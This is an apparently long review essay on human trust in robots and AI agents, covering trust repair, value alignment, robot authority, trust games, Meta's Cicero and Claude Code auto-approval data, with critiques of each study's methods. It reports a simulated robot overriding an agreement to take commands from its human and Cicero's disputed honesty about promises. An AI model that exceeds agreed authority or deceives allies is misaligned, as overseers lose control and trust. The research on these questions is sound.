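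A robot that refuses to help conflicts with its human teammate more directly than one that takes a detour. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), 38 participants played a firefighting game in which a robot teammate declined to help them right away. The researchers compared refusals with and without an explanation and tracked trust over time. They expected that users working away from the robot might doubt its integrity, because these users couldn't see what else needed its attention. From the refusal alone, a user couldn't tell whether the robot was rescuing someone or no longer following the mission's priorities.

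Any advantage of an explanation may also be temporary. Rosenthal and Carter (2020), in *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, had people supervise a robot while doing another task. Explaining the robot's behaviour made a difference at first, but after several trials participants trusted it equally whether or not they had received an explanation, presumably because they had learned from watching it. Some changes in trust also showed up in how participants handled the two tasks but not in their survey answers. This is a problem for experiments with videos, which depend heavily on self-reports.

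### Fitting a robot's values to a person

If people trust agents that share their priorities, one remedy for divergence is for the agent to learn and adopt those priorities. Bhat, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested this in two experiments with 54 University of Michigan students in total. Each participant guided a soldier through 40 sites in a simulated town where gunmen might be hiding. At every site, a robotic adviser recommended either sending in an armoured robot, which took about 15 seconds, or going in without it. The soldier lost 5 points of health on meeting a gunman without the robot's protection. The adviser and the participant could therefore have the same mission but disagree about how much time to spend avoiding a given risk.

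Each participant worked with three advisers in turn. One kept its own fixed values and assumed that the participant shared them. Another learned the participant's values from her choices and used them to predict her behaviour, but still based its advice on its own values. The third, the adaptive adviser, learned her values and adopted them.

In one experiment, with 30 participants, the adviser's learning started from an estimate of what people cared about, based on earlier players of the same game who also came from the student population. In the other, with 24 participants, the adviser started with no information about what people cared about.

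| | Fixed values | Learned hers, kept its own | Learned and adopted hers |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting estimate (30 people)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Followed advice (out of 40) | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 4.3 | 4.1 | 3.7 |
| Team performance | 61 | 60 | 56 |
| **No starting estimate (24 people)** | | | |
| Average trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
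| Followed advice (out of 40) | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
| Intention to rely on it (1 to 7) | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| Team performance | 46 | 49 | 52 |

Without a starting estimate, adapting to the participant raised average trust by 0.23 over the fixed adviser, more than one standard deviation. Based on a calculation from the reported test statistics, the choice of adviser accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation in trust that remained after allowing for differences between people, compared with about 1 per cent when there was a good starting estimate. Adapting helped only when the robot would otherwise have had the wrong values, and the typical student's values were already close enough to those of most other students.

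With the good estimate, participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive adviser than on the fixed one. Bhat, Shi and colleagues suggest that the adaptive adviser's small adjustments made it seem less predictable. If they are right, personalisation has the same disadvantage as an update, because users have to keep revising their expectations of what the agent will do, even though it gets slightly closer to what they want.

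The team's measured performance didn't differ significantly between advisers in either experiment, although participants in the second thought they did better with the adaptive one. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports the 24-person experiment again and offers an explanation. Participants could see the estimated threat at each site, which was usually enough for them to decide without advice. They made much the same choices with all three advisers, and the adaptive one learned to recommend what they were going to do anyway.

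Following 36 recommendations instead of 28 therefore doesn't necessarily show greater reliance, because a participant who would have made the same 36 choices alone hasn't relied on the adviser. An adviser that agrees with her is pleasant and reduces her workload, but it would be more useful if it had information she didn't and could change her mind.

Bhat and colleagues also ran a simulation that helps explain when conflicting values matter. An unprotected injury and the delay from sending the armoured robot each carry a 10-point penalty, which the person and the robot each multiply by the weight they give to health or time. If a person gives health a weight of 0.7 and time 0.3, her penalty is 7 points for an injury and 3 for a delay. If the robot weights them equally, both penalties are 5 points, so it never recommends sending the armoured robot, because the delay is certain and the injury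 is only possible.

In the simulation, the person judges each recommendation by its outcome. Going in unprotected turns out badly if a site contains a threat and well otherwise. If 30 per cent of sites contain a threat, she will therefore think the robot was right to recommend this 70 per cent of the time. That figure drops to 30 per cent if 70 per cent of sites contain a threat, although their disagreement about values is unchanged.

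The simulation also produced low trust when the person and the robot were both extremely cautious. A robot that recommends protection everywhere seems to have wasted time at every site where nothing happens. The person loses trust in the advice, even though it follows from her own values, because she judges it by what happened rather than what could have happened. Bhat and colleagues conclude that complete alignment may not always be best and suggest looking for a middle ground. Another option would be to show people the risk they avoided, so that they could judge the advice by what the robot knew when it gave it.

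### An unethical teammate

*The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance* reports an experiment with teams of two humans and an AI secretly played by a research assistant. Over three missions, the AI took either ethical or unethical actions, and participants rated their trust in both teammates after each mission.

The AI's unethical actions affected nearly every measure of trust in it, including how closely participants monitored it, how confident they were in it and how much they feared it. Trust changed over time, but by the third mission it had returned to its level after the first. Participants' trust in the AI and in their human teammate was not significantly related to their own performance. The paper contrasts this with earlier research in which the AI had failed through incompetence.

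The recovery doesn't show that trust returned to its level before any wrongdoing, because participants gave their first ratings after the first mission, when the AI had already acted. For example, someone who would have given the AI 80 points before the experiment might rate it 60 after the first mission, 50 after the second and 60 after the third. Their trust would be back at its first measured level but still 20 points below where it began.

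People may also have got used to the AI's conduct or decided that it didn't threaten them personally, but neither would be a reason to trust it more. If an agent is still behaving unethically in its third mission, a recovery in trust means that its users have become less alert to that behaviour. Only a comparison with an agent that had stopped behaving unethically would show whether users were responding to better behaviour.

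The AI's behaviour also had little effect on most measures of participants' trust in each other, but it did reduce their fear, paranoia and scepticism towards their human teammate. Perhaps the human seemed safer compared with the AI. Similarly, Bailey's participants gave a supposed human higher scores when the AI beside it was less reliable.

### Apologies and promises

Trust repair is what an agent or its maker does to regain trust after a violation. Esther Kox, of the Dutch research organisation TNO, and her colleagues have studied it in several experiments with military settings. In one, reported in *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (2022), Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt showed 64 civilians and 65 military participants videos of a search through two abandoned buildings. A small drone flew ahead and reported on each floor whether it had detected danger. Halfway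 through each building, it gave wrong advice.

The drone said how certain it was of its advice in one building but not in the other. After the mistake, about half of the participants heard it express regret and explain the error, while the others heard nothing. Participants rated their trust before the mistake, after it, and again after the apology or silence.

Both samples trusted the drone more when it stated its uncertainty. Among civilians, stating uncertainty also reduced the fall in trust after the mistake, and an apology led to a greater recovery. Kox and colleagues didn't find these last two effects among military participants, and suggest that designers should take an organisation's culture into account. The evidence that soldiers and civilians differ is weaker than these results suggest, because with only 30 to 35 people in each apology condition, an effect of the same size could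 easily reach statistical significance in one sample but not the other.

A promise carries more risk than an apology because it states an intent that people can check against the robot's later behaviour. In *Robot Broken Promise* (2023), a robot that made a promise and then broke it lost significantly more trust than one that gave a general apology. This reaction is sensible, because a broken promise is evidence about whether the robot will keep future promises and about how it will perform.

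### Promising and giving up authority

An agent can back up a promise by giving up some of its power to break it. *Put Words into Action* (Kroon, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, compared a promise alone with a promise plus a reduction in the agent's authority. Thirty participants each led a simulated search-and-rescue team with two robots. RescueBot explored on its own, while HelperBot took orders, and the team had agreed at the start that the human would control it.

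About four minutes into the mission, RescueBot broke this agreement. It ordered HelperBot to help clear an obstacle or rescue a victim without asking the human, although this still served the mission. It then promised to do better. For half the participants, it also switched to a lower level of autonomy, in which it recommended actions instead of deciding on them, and gave them a button to stop it from working with HelperBot.

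| Average trust score | Promise only | Promise and reduced authority |
|---|---|---|
| Before the violation | 66.3 | 63.8 |
| After the violation | 60.2 | 61.7 |
| After the repair attempt | 58.8 | 55.1 |
| Change after the repair attempt | −1.4 | −5.9 |

Trust kept falling in both groups, and Kroon found no significant difference between them. Since everyone received a promise, the experiment can't show whether trust would have fallen further without one. The simulation may also have contributed to the decline, because it slowed from about a tenth of a second per step to over a second as the mission went on. Participants complained about slow robots, and their irritation could have lowered their trust ratings.

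The result doesn't show that the two strategies work equally well. The difference between the changes in the two groups was 4.5 points, in favour of the promise alone. With 15 people per group and the standard deviations Kroon reports (10.8 and 11.9), a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 13 points in favour of the promise alone to 4 points in favour of reduced authority. RescueBot's violation had lowered trust by only about 4 points on average, so the difference between the strategies could be several times larger than the damage they were supposed to repair.

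If the true difference were 5 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five. Researchers would need a larger experiment to show that the strategies are equivalent, with about 90 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of establishing that two equally good strategies differ by less than 5 points. They would also have to decide in advance what difference is too small to matter, which a finding of "no significant difference" doesn't require.

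The result may also be unclear because some participants didn't notice or mind the violation, and so had nothing to forgive. In their comments, some said RescueBot's independence was helpful, and one said the robots had only followed orders. Kroon suggests that the longer promise and the button may have reminded participants of what RescueBot had done, and that the button gave them one more thing to manage.

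Participants' use of the button is more informative than their ratings. Nine of the 15 who had it used it to stop RescueBot from working with HelperBot. Five of these later restored permission for good, and the other four ended the mission with the robots separated. The button thus let participants take back their authority, see how things went and hand it over again, which is useful whether or not their trust scores rise.

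Researchers should arguably test reduced authority differently from an apology because, as Webb and Hunt argue, it lowers how much trust the human needs. If RescueBot can no longer send HelperBot away without permission, the human can work with it safely even if she trusts it less. A trust questionnaire would record this as a failed repair. A better measure would be how much harm RescueBot could still do and how much useful work it could still do.

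### Restored trust and calibrated trust

*Maintaining Human-AI Trust* (Kox, 2025) defines a trust violation as any behaviour by an AI agent that reduces a person's trust in it. Kox also argues that teams should aim for the right amount of trust, not the maximum. A violation can therefore be useful when someone trusts an agent too much, because it may bring their trust closer to the level the agent deserves. A successful apology would then undo that improvement.

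Suppose an agent completes 90 per cent of its tasks and its user expects that. Then an update cuts its success rate to 60 per cent, and after several failures she expects 65. If an apology raises her expectation to 85, she goes from overestimating the agent by 5 points to overestimating it by 25. If the failures instead came from a temporary fault that the developer has since fixed, the agent is back at 90 per cent, and the same apology reduces her underestimate from 25 points to 5. An experiment that measured only her trust would record a 20-point recovery in both cases.

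Researchers could tell these cases apart by separately varying whether the agent apologises and whether its developer has fixed the fault. After an apology, trust should recover more when the fault has been fixed. If it recovers equally either way, the apology has restored trust without calibrating it. The experiment would need to run long enough after the apology to show whether people notice that an unfixed agent is still failing.

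By this standard, the drone's statements of uncertainty in the house searches are more promising than its apologies. If the drone reports that it is 70 per cent sure, its partner can tell when to be careful, and a single mistake shouldn't change her view of it much. But this works only if the stated figure is accurate. If the drone is right just half the time when it reports 70 per cent, its statements will encourage overtrust and also protect it from some of the blame.

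The cause of a trust violation also affects what a user needs to know afterwards. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, by Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, compares harm from a human or robot partner's mistaken assessment, such as missing a threat, with harm from a deliberate choice, such as taking a faster route over a safer one. After an error, the user needs to know whether the agent has become better at detecting threats. Better detection wouldn't help after a choice, because the agent may have understood the danger and accepted it. The user then needs to know whether it would weigh speed against safety in the same way again. She can't learn this from an expression of regret, but she could from a change in the agent's instructions or a rule that it must ask her before taking the faster route.

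## Experiments in which the AI has equal or greater power

When an agent must ask before it acts, its human partner keeps decision authority. Some experiments give part of that authority to the AI. Others give the AI a senior rank or its own payoff, or limit the user's right to intervene. Each change reduces only one part of the human's usual power advantage, so the AI often has less power than the design suggests.

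### Discretion and rank

*The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent* (2022) reports an experiment in which 340 people recruited online judged an autonomous security robot. The researchers varied the robot's decision authority and described its intent as either benevolent or self-protective. Participants trusted the benevolent robot more. Intent and authority also interacted in several ways, which suggests that a robot's intent may matter most when the robot has discretion over how to act on that intent.

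This makes sense because a robot's priorities determine who gets hurt if it decides for itself when to use its weapon, whereas a guard's intentions matter more if the robot needs the guard's permission. The effect on trust is also clearer than in the 2021 experiment with a security robot, where stated intent affected how trustworthy the robot seemed. Perhaps people find an unflattering statement easier to believe, since few makers would announce that their robot protects itself first unless this were true. If so, the self-protective description may have lowered trust more than the benevolent one raised it, and comparing the two can't separate these effects.

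Participants did not give up any power by judging the robot. They also wanted to use it in a military setting more than in a public one, perhaps because more of them expected to meet it in public.

Rank gives an AI less authority than discretion does. In *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* (Gall and Stanton, 2024), 31 people in Australia held a two-star rank in a simulated air-traffic game and worked with six artificial teammates in turn. Three teammates looked human and greeted the participant aloud, and three looked like machines and stayed silent. Each set included a one-star subordinate, a two-star peer and a three-star superior. Participants had 40 seconds per mission to guide aircraft past a danger zone. They could accept, reject or ignore a teammate's recommendations, or steer the aircraft themselves. All the teammates made errors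 at the same rate.

Gall and Stanton expected people to trust a human-like superior more than a human-like subordinate, as soldiers often do. Instead, participants' odds of accepting a recommendation were 1.56 times as high with one-star subordinates as with three-star superiors. If they accepted 20 per cent of a superior's recommendations, for example, they would accept about 28 per cent of a subordinate's.

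The way the researchers counted decisions may account for much of this difference. The design gave each rank the same number of missions, but they recorded 3,231 decisions with three-star teammates and only 2,235 with one-star teammates. If participants had accepted a third of the 1,688 accepted recommendations from each rank, the larger number of decisions with three-star teammates would by itself produce an odds ratio of 1.6. Participants may have resisted their superiors' advice more often, but the missions with three-star teammates may also have been busier.

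The experiment also failed a check on whether rank had worked as intended. After each mission, participants rated their teammate from 1 (follower) to 7 (leader), and all six teammates averaged between 3.75 and 3.95. Gall and Stanton suggest that participants based these ratings on the teammate's performance rather than its stars, though some did mention the stars in their comments. But a three-star teammate, nominally the participant's superior, had no more power than a one-star teammate, because both could only make recommendations and the participant made every decision.

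The stars did affect blame. On a seven-point scale, participants blamed human-like superiors 0.62 points more than human-like subordinates, and 0.92 points more in difficult missions. If an organisation gives its software a senior title, employees may therefore blame the software more when something goes wrong, even if the employees still make all the decisions.

### A robot in charge

A robot has more authority if it runs the session. *Persuasive robots should avoid authority* (Saunderson and Nejat, 2021) tested this with Pepper, a humanoid robot that offered people advice on memory and attention tasks. *Humanoid robots that behave with less authority are more persuasive*, from University of Toronto Engineering, describes two kinds of authority in the experiment. Formal authority comes from a role, such as teacher or boss. Real authority comes from controlling decisions, often about rewards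 and punishments.

For half of the 32 participants, Pepper was the experimenter. According to Popular Science's *Do we trust robots enough to put them in charge?*, it called them in when they knocked and invited them to sit down, with no other human in the room. For the other half, Saunderson ran the session and introduced Pepper as a helper. Participants answered a question, heard Pepper's suggestion and could then change their answer.

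Pepper was more persuasive as a helper than when it was in charge. Popular Science reports a success rate of around 60 per cent with both men and women when it was a helper, compared with around 25 per cent with men and 45 per cent with women when it was in charge. The difference between the sexes is uncertain because each condition had only 16 people.

Saunderson offers two explanations. People may not accept a robot as a legitimate authority because they share no identity or history with it, or they may feel that a robot in charge threatens their independence. The experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. If the cause is unfamiliarity, the problem may fade as people get used to working with robots, but if people feel threatened, it could get worse as robots gain more power.

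Pepper also controlled small payments, and it was more persuasive when it offered money for correct answers than when it imposed penalties for wrong ones. Saunderson and Nejat relate this to prospect theory, which holds that people tend to avoid risk when they stand to gain and accept it when they hope to avoid a loss. If participants saw Pepper's suggestion as safer than their own guess, they would take it when playing for a reward but gamble on their own answer when facing a penalty. However, University of Toronto Engineering describes the rewards as coming first. If that was the order for every participant, practice at the tasks could explain some of the difference.

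An authority may not need to persuade people, since a manager can tell an employee to do a job a certain way even if the employee thinks it's a mistake. Popular Science reports that most participants in the authority condition were following Pepper's hints by the end, and that all of them finished the session. But they may have been obeying a researcher they assumed was behind the robot, rather than Pepper itself. They were taking part in a university experiment while Saunderson watched through a camera, and some looked around for the missing person when they came in.

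### The right to intervene

Participants in Gall and Stanton's study could reject their teammates' advice, and those in Saunderson and Nejat's could keep their own answers. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) took this kind of control away from some users. In the study, 248 people used an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model, for six simulated errands such as exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip. The assistant wrote a plan, then carried it out step by step.

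One group could edit the plan, another could correct the assistant's actions as it worked, a third could do both and a fourth could do neither. The table shows how often the assistant got the right result, on average and in three of the errands.

| | No intervention | Actions only | Plan only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six errands | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
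| Alarm (good plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip (good plan, frequent errors in carrying it out) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Intervention helped when the assistant had made a mistake but could do harm when it hadn't. Editing gave the currency exchange some chance of success, but it also spoiled some correct alarm plans. Similarly, in the off-switch game, a human's veto is worth less when the agent is seldom wrong. A newer agent would probably make fewer mistakes on tasks like these, so users would have fewer mistakes to correct and more good plans they could spoil.

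Having control didn't significantly change how much people trusted the assistant, and it didn't make their trust better calibrated. He and colleagues counted trust in a plan as calibrated if the user trusted a plan of the highest quality or distrusted a worse one. In all four groups, trust was calibrated about half the time. The paper's figures for the group with no control imply that users trusted 86 per cent of the flawed plans and 87 per cent of the good ones, so they apparently couldn't tell good plans from flawed ones. He and colleagues suggest that the plans were plausible enough to mislead people.

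Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could correct actions, 114 did so at least once. They also found the work more demanding. A company that adds approval steps to an agent may therefore see many corrections and conclude that users are supervising it well, even if they can't tell good plans from bad ones.

Of these experiments, this one tests loss of control most directly, but the users had little reason to mind losing control. The errands involved no real money. A good plan and a correct result each earned the user a five-pence bonus, so the six errands could add at most 60 pence to their pay. Someone who can't stop an agent from spending their savings might trust it much less.

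### One round of the trust game

A person can also depend on an AI when it decides how much money she gets. Economists study this kind of dependence with the trust game. *Writing with AI boosts trust-building efficiency* describes the standard version. One player receives some money and decides how much to send to the other. The amount sent triples, and the other player then decides how much to return.

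Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, used a simpler version, with each point worth two cents. The first player could end the game, giving both players 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player could give them both 70 points, or take 100 and leave the first player with nothing.

If the first player thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that her partner will share, leaving the decision to her partner is worth 0.6 × 70 = 42 points on average, which is better than a certain 30. At 40 per cent, it would be worth only 28 points, and ending the game would be better. The two choices are equally good at 30/70, or about 43 per cent. If she goes ahead, she can't monitor her partner or take back her decision. She is vulnerable, as Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's definition of trust requires, though she can lose only 60 cents.

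### Trusting an AI and exploiting it

Karpus and colleagues told some participants they were playing with a person and others that they were playing with an AI. In the main experiments, the AI's choices copied the behaviour of earlier human players. The researchers also used other games in which each player chooses between cooperating and acting selfishly.

| Game and role | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
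|---|---|---|
| Trust game, first player | 74% | 78% |
| Trust game, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |
| Reciprocity game, final choice | 43% | 22% |

People playing first were about as willing to depend on an AI as on a person. But when an AI depended on them, they were less than half as likely to share as when a person did. The second player moves after seeing what the first has done, so distrust doesn't explain the difference. Participants in this role had also expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human (83 and 79 per cent).

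Karpus and colleagues used the stag hunt to test whether people exploited the AI because they enjoyed beating a machine. In this game, both players get 100 points if they cooperate. A player who defects against a cooperative partner gets 50, and the partner gets nothing. Someone who mainly wanted to beat the AI should have defected, yet people cooperated with it almost as often as with humans, and the difference was not statistically significant. People took advantage of the AI when doing so earned them more money.

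In the reciprocity game, the human could exploit a partner who had just taken a risk for them and had no prospect of a larger reward for doing so. People who exploited their partner felt much less guilty if it was an AI. This may be reasonable, since a program doesn't suffer from losing points.

People's lower rate of cooperation with AI could change how AI agents behave. A human who trusts another human in this game can expect 0.75 × 70 = 53 points. An AI that trusts a human can expect 0.34 × 70 = 24 points, less than the 30 it would get by ending the game, so an agent that learned to maximise its own points would stop trusting people. Karpus and colleagues warn that machines could become less cooperative if they learn from how people treat them.

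The exploited party in these games is a program, but in real life a program often acts for a person or company. In some later experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI earned money for an institution, and participants still exploited it in the trust game. Karpus and colleagues accept that this is not the same as taking money from a particular person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* comes closer, because an AI sometimes made decisions in a person's place, either by that person's choice or by random draw. In all five of its games, participants made choices that lowered payoffs when dealing with the AI. People may therefore not treat an AI that acts for someone as they would treat that person.

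Country of residence also makes a difference. *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai et al., 2025) compared 600 people in Japan with the 604 people in the United States who had played the trust game and the prisoner's dilemma for the earlier study. The Japanese participants played the same games, cooperated as much with AI agents as with humans, and felt much the same about exploiting either. The researchers had predicted at least some exploitation of AI in Japan, which makes the result more convincing than if they had looked for an explanation afterwards. The study doesn't establish what causes the difference between the countries, but designers shouldn't assume that the American result applies to people in general.

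### Learning over many rounds

It takes more than one round to show how people respond to an AI's record. *Humans Adjust Trust Based on Experience, AI Prefers Humans Regardless* describes a 50-round trust game in which people met partners who were either trustworthy or untrustworthy and appeared as either humans or AI agents. People gradually invested more in trustworthy partners and less in untrustworthy ones. They learned from experience even when they met a different partner every time.

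ChatGPT-3.5 also played as an investor. It preferred partners labelled as human and didn't adjust to how they had behaved. This was an early model, so the result is weak evidence about how current agents would invest. But it illustrates a risk in treating an AI as an equal partner, because the AI's apparent generosity may not be a response to anything the human has done.

People may also react differently when an AI, rather than a human, fails to cooperate. *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?* (Tan, Li and Wu, 2025) found that participants in a repeated trust game had no initial preference for humans or AI. Over time they came to trust the AI more, and they were more tolerant when it didn't cooperate.

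Tan and colleagues modelled this with reinforcement learning, in which a person corrects their expectation by a fraction of the difference between it and what happened. Suppose a player thinks their partner has an 80 per cent chance of cooperating, but the partner doesn't cooperate. If the player corrects by 30 per cent of the difference for a human partner, their estimate falls to 56 per cent. If they correct by only 10 per cent for an AI, it falls to 72 per cent. With these invented rates, and the payoffs that Karpus and colleagues used, a player should stop trusting the human after two failures in a row but would keep trusting the AI until the sixth.

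Patience like this is useful after a few random mistakes but expensive if an update has made the AI permanently less cooperative.

People can also tolerate an AI and still exploit it. In a trust game, the first player decides whether to depend on a partner, and the second decides whether to honour that trust. Someone could willingly depend on an AI because they think it is reliable, and still take all the points when it depends on them.

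### Cooperation in groups

People in a group may not know which member is responsible for what. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) put each participant in a group with two other people and a computer-controlled player labelled as either human or AI. In each of ten rounds, every member received 100 tokens and chose how many to contribute to a shared account. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four.

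If everyone contributes all 100 of their tokens, each member ends the round with 150. If one member keeps her 100 tokens while the others contribute all of theirs, she ends with 212.5 and each of the others with 112.5. A member gets back only 0.375 tokens for each one she contributes, so she earns more in each round by keeping her tokens, even though the group earns less in total.

The label had no detectable effect on contributions, which differed between the two conditions by an estimated 0.4 tokens among the 236 participants in the final sample. Mutzner and colleagues also ran an equivalence test, which ruled out an effect of five tokens or more in either direction. That range may be slightly too narrow, because their main model allowed for differences between individuals but not between groups, and members of the same group influence each other.

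Mutzner and colleagues correctly conclude that people responded to the group's behaviour and not to the label, but the response was weak. For each extra token the others contributed in one round, apparently averaged per person, a participant contributed about 0.14 more in the next. A computer player that gave everything instead of nothing would raise the average of the other three players by 33 tokens, and the participant's next contribution by about 5. People's own previous contributions predicted their behaviour more strongly than the group's did.

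The computer player's behaviour made little difference either. It always gave 100 tokens in some groups, gave nothing in others and matched the group's previous average in the rest, yet participants' contributions didn't differ significantly. Participants saw only the group's total, so they couldn't tell what any one member had given. Since the player's generosity had no significant effect, it is unsurprising that its label had none.

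These results are compatible with the finding that people exploit cooperative AI agents. In the trust game, an American who took all the points hurt only the AI, whereas keeping tokens in the group game would also have hurt two people. Participants in the group game may have been just as indifferent to the AI's earnings and contributed for the sake of the humans. Mutzner and colleagues similarly suggest that a human majority protects cooperation. Researchers could test this by replacing the humans with AI agents one at a time and showing participants what each member contributes.

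Experiments could also give the AI a way to respond to selfishness. Mutzner and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Makovi and others in which people cooperated less in groups where they believed that all their partners were machines. Punishment increased cooperation but didn't raise it to the level of human groups, whereas combining punishment with rewards did. People may therefore cooperate less with machines partly because machines can't reward or punish them. But someone who cooperates to avoid a fine may not trust the machine any more than before.

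### An AI that plays to win

The AI agents in these cooperation games mostly copied people or followed a fixed rule, so they had payoffs but didn't pursue them. Cicero, a program that Meta announced in 2022, had its own winning condition in Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe. Players negotiate in private, write down their moves and reveal them at the same time. A player usually needs allies to advance, but promises aren't binding and only one player can win outright.

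Cicero, Meta's AI agent for the board game Diplomacy, was much closer to being its human partners' equal than a teammate with three stars on its shirt was. It had the same kinds of pieces and moves as they did, and could attack an ally who had left a border undefended. Meta reported that Cicero scored more than twice the human players' average over 40 games in an online league.

Meta designed Cicero's messages to match the moves it was planning, though critics have disputed how honest it was in practice. Cicero could also revise its plans as negotiations continued, so even a sincere promise could be out of date by the time the players moved. Its ally would learn of the change only when the moves were revealed, and could be harmed by it as much as by a lie.

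The other players seem to have taken Cicero for a human, so its success is poor evidence about trust in an AI that is openly a rival. Karpus and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which algorithms learned to get people to cooperate, but cooperation collapsed once people knew that their partner was a machine and not another human. Cicero's allies might have reacted the same way if they had known, or they might have kept working with it as long as the alliance suited them, as Diplomacy players do with human rivals they don't trust.

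### Untested kinds of power

None of these studies tested an AI manager that could assign work, set someone's pay or dismiss them, or let the AI make the final decision on something with serious consequences for the participant. The AI also had nothing of its own at stake, because losing points or a game makes no difference to a program that wasn't built to pursue points or wins. Gall and Stanton's participants met teammates of different ranks, but no participant in these studies worked with an agent for a while and then saw it gain authority over them. An update could cause this, for example by allowing a coding agent to merge changes that used to need an engineer's approval.

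The trust game could be changed slightly to give the AI some power, by letting it refuse to trust anyone who had exploited it. Over five rounds, a second player who always shared would earn 5 × 70 = 350 points. One who took everything in the first round would earn 100 points, then 30 in each of the other four, for a total of 220. If Americans then shared with the AI as often as with a human who had the same power, their earlier exploitation probably came from knowing that the AI couldn't respond. If they still exploited the AI more often than the human, even though they earned less by doing so, the more likely cause would be their attitude to machines. The researchers should keep the number of rounds secret, so that the threat of losing the AI's trust lasts until the end.

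A laboratory experiment can't reproduce the position of someone who needs their job, because participants must be free to leave and usually have little to lose by doing so. Researchers could make leaving more expensive by paying a bonus only to those who finish. But they would then have to measure trust in another way, because someone who can't afford to leave may accept every decision the AI makes without trusting it. They could offer participants a chance, partway through, to transfer the AI's authority to a human or take it back themselves without penalty.

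## How users of deployed AI systems extend trust and react to updates

Users of Claude Code hand authority to an AI agent and take it back in their ordinary work. By default, the tool asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Users can turn these requests off, a setting called full auto-approval, and can interrupt Claude at any time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's logs to measure how often users do each. These users had more at stake than participants in a trust game because the agent was working on their own projects.

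### More autonomy and more interruptions

New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, used full auto-approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40 per cent. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for users with about 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops, typically about 45 seconds.

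Anthropic explains these two trends, which would conflict if interruptions were a sign of distrust, as a change in how people supervise. People who approve every action can refuse a bad one before it happens, so they seldom need to interrupt, while those who let Claude run give up that chance and correct it by interrupting.

This is plausible, but the change in settings probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If sessions are equally long and nothing else changes, an increase in auto-approval from 20 to 40 per cent of sessions would raise interruptions from 5 to 9 per cent of turns only if users interrupted 21 per cent of turns with auto-approval on and 1 per cent with it off. With a smaller gap, such as 10 and 3.75 per cent, interruptions would rise only to 6.25 per cent. Experienced users therefore probably interrupt more even under the same settings. Anthropic suggests that they may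 attempt harder tasks or have a better sense of when Claude needs help.

Users also interrupt for reasons other than catching a mistake. Anthropic had Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32 per cent, the user supplied missing technical context or a correction. In 17 per cent, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user already had enough help to continue alone.

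### Whether experience increases trust

Anthropic describes the gradual rise in auto-approval as a sign that trust accumulates steadily, but notes that the default settings may explain part of the rise. Everyone starts with manual approval, so users who want to give the agent more autonomy from the beginning have to find the setting first. This delay should matter most in the first few sessions and can't easily explain an increase that continues for hundreds more. But the smooth curve doesn't prove that each person's trust grew smoothly. If a thousand users each switched abruptly once, at different times, their average would also rise gradually.

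The same curve could appear if cautious users quit more often than others, even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve and the other 80 never do. If 50 of the cautious users quit and everyone else stays, auto-approval rises from 20 to 40 per cent of the remaining users. The people who reached 750 sessions were certainly unusual. Anthropic counted only users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and published its results five months later, so even the earliest must have averaged about five sessions a day. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to compare each user's later sessions with their earlier ones.

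Claude Code was also improving. Between August and December 2025, its success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Users reached their 750th session months after their first, so they may have given the tool more freedom because it had improved. That trust would be calibrated, but it would be a response to the new version rather than to long experience with the old one.

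Anthropic has some evidence that model improvement is not the only reason turns grew longer. The longest 0.1 per cent of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October and January, and they grew smoothly instead of jumping with each new model. They shortened somewhat after mid-January. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and Anthropic thinks the new users may have lowered the figure. If so, a measure of how much autonomy people grant can fall even when every existing user grants as much as before.

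Anthropic sells the product it studied, and outsiders can't inspect the logs. The company concludes that regulators shouldn't require approval of every action, a rule that would make its product slower to use. This conflict of interest is less of a problem for the counts of approvals and interruptions than for the reasons behind them, which Claude itself classified. Anthropic states many of the study's limits, including that results from software development may not apply to other work.

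Trusting an agent is less risky in software than in most other work, because a user can run the code and see whether it works. In a separate sample of about a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built, only 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. A user is less vulnerable when she lets an agent work unchecked on code that she can test and restore than when she lets it send payments, so a 40 per cent auto-approval rate for coding is weak evidence of what people would allow an agent to do with payments.

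### Approval fatigue

People may also turn off approval requests because they are tired of them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of approval requests, and describes approval fatigue, in which users who see many requests stop paying close attention to what they approve.

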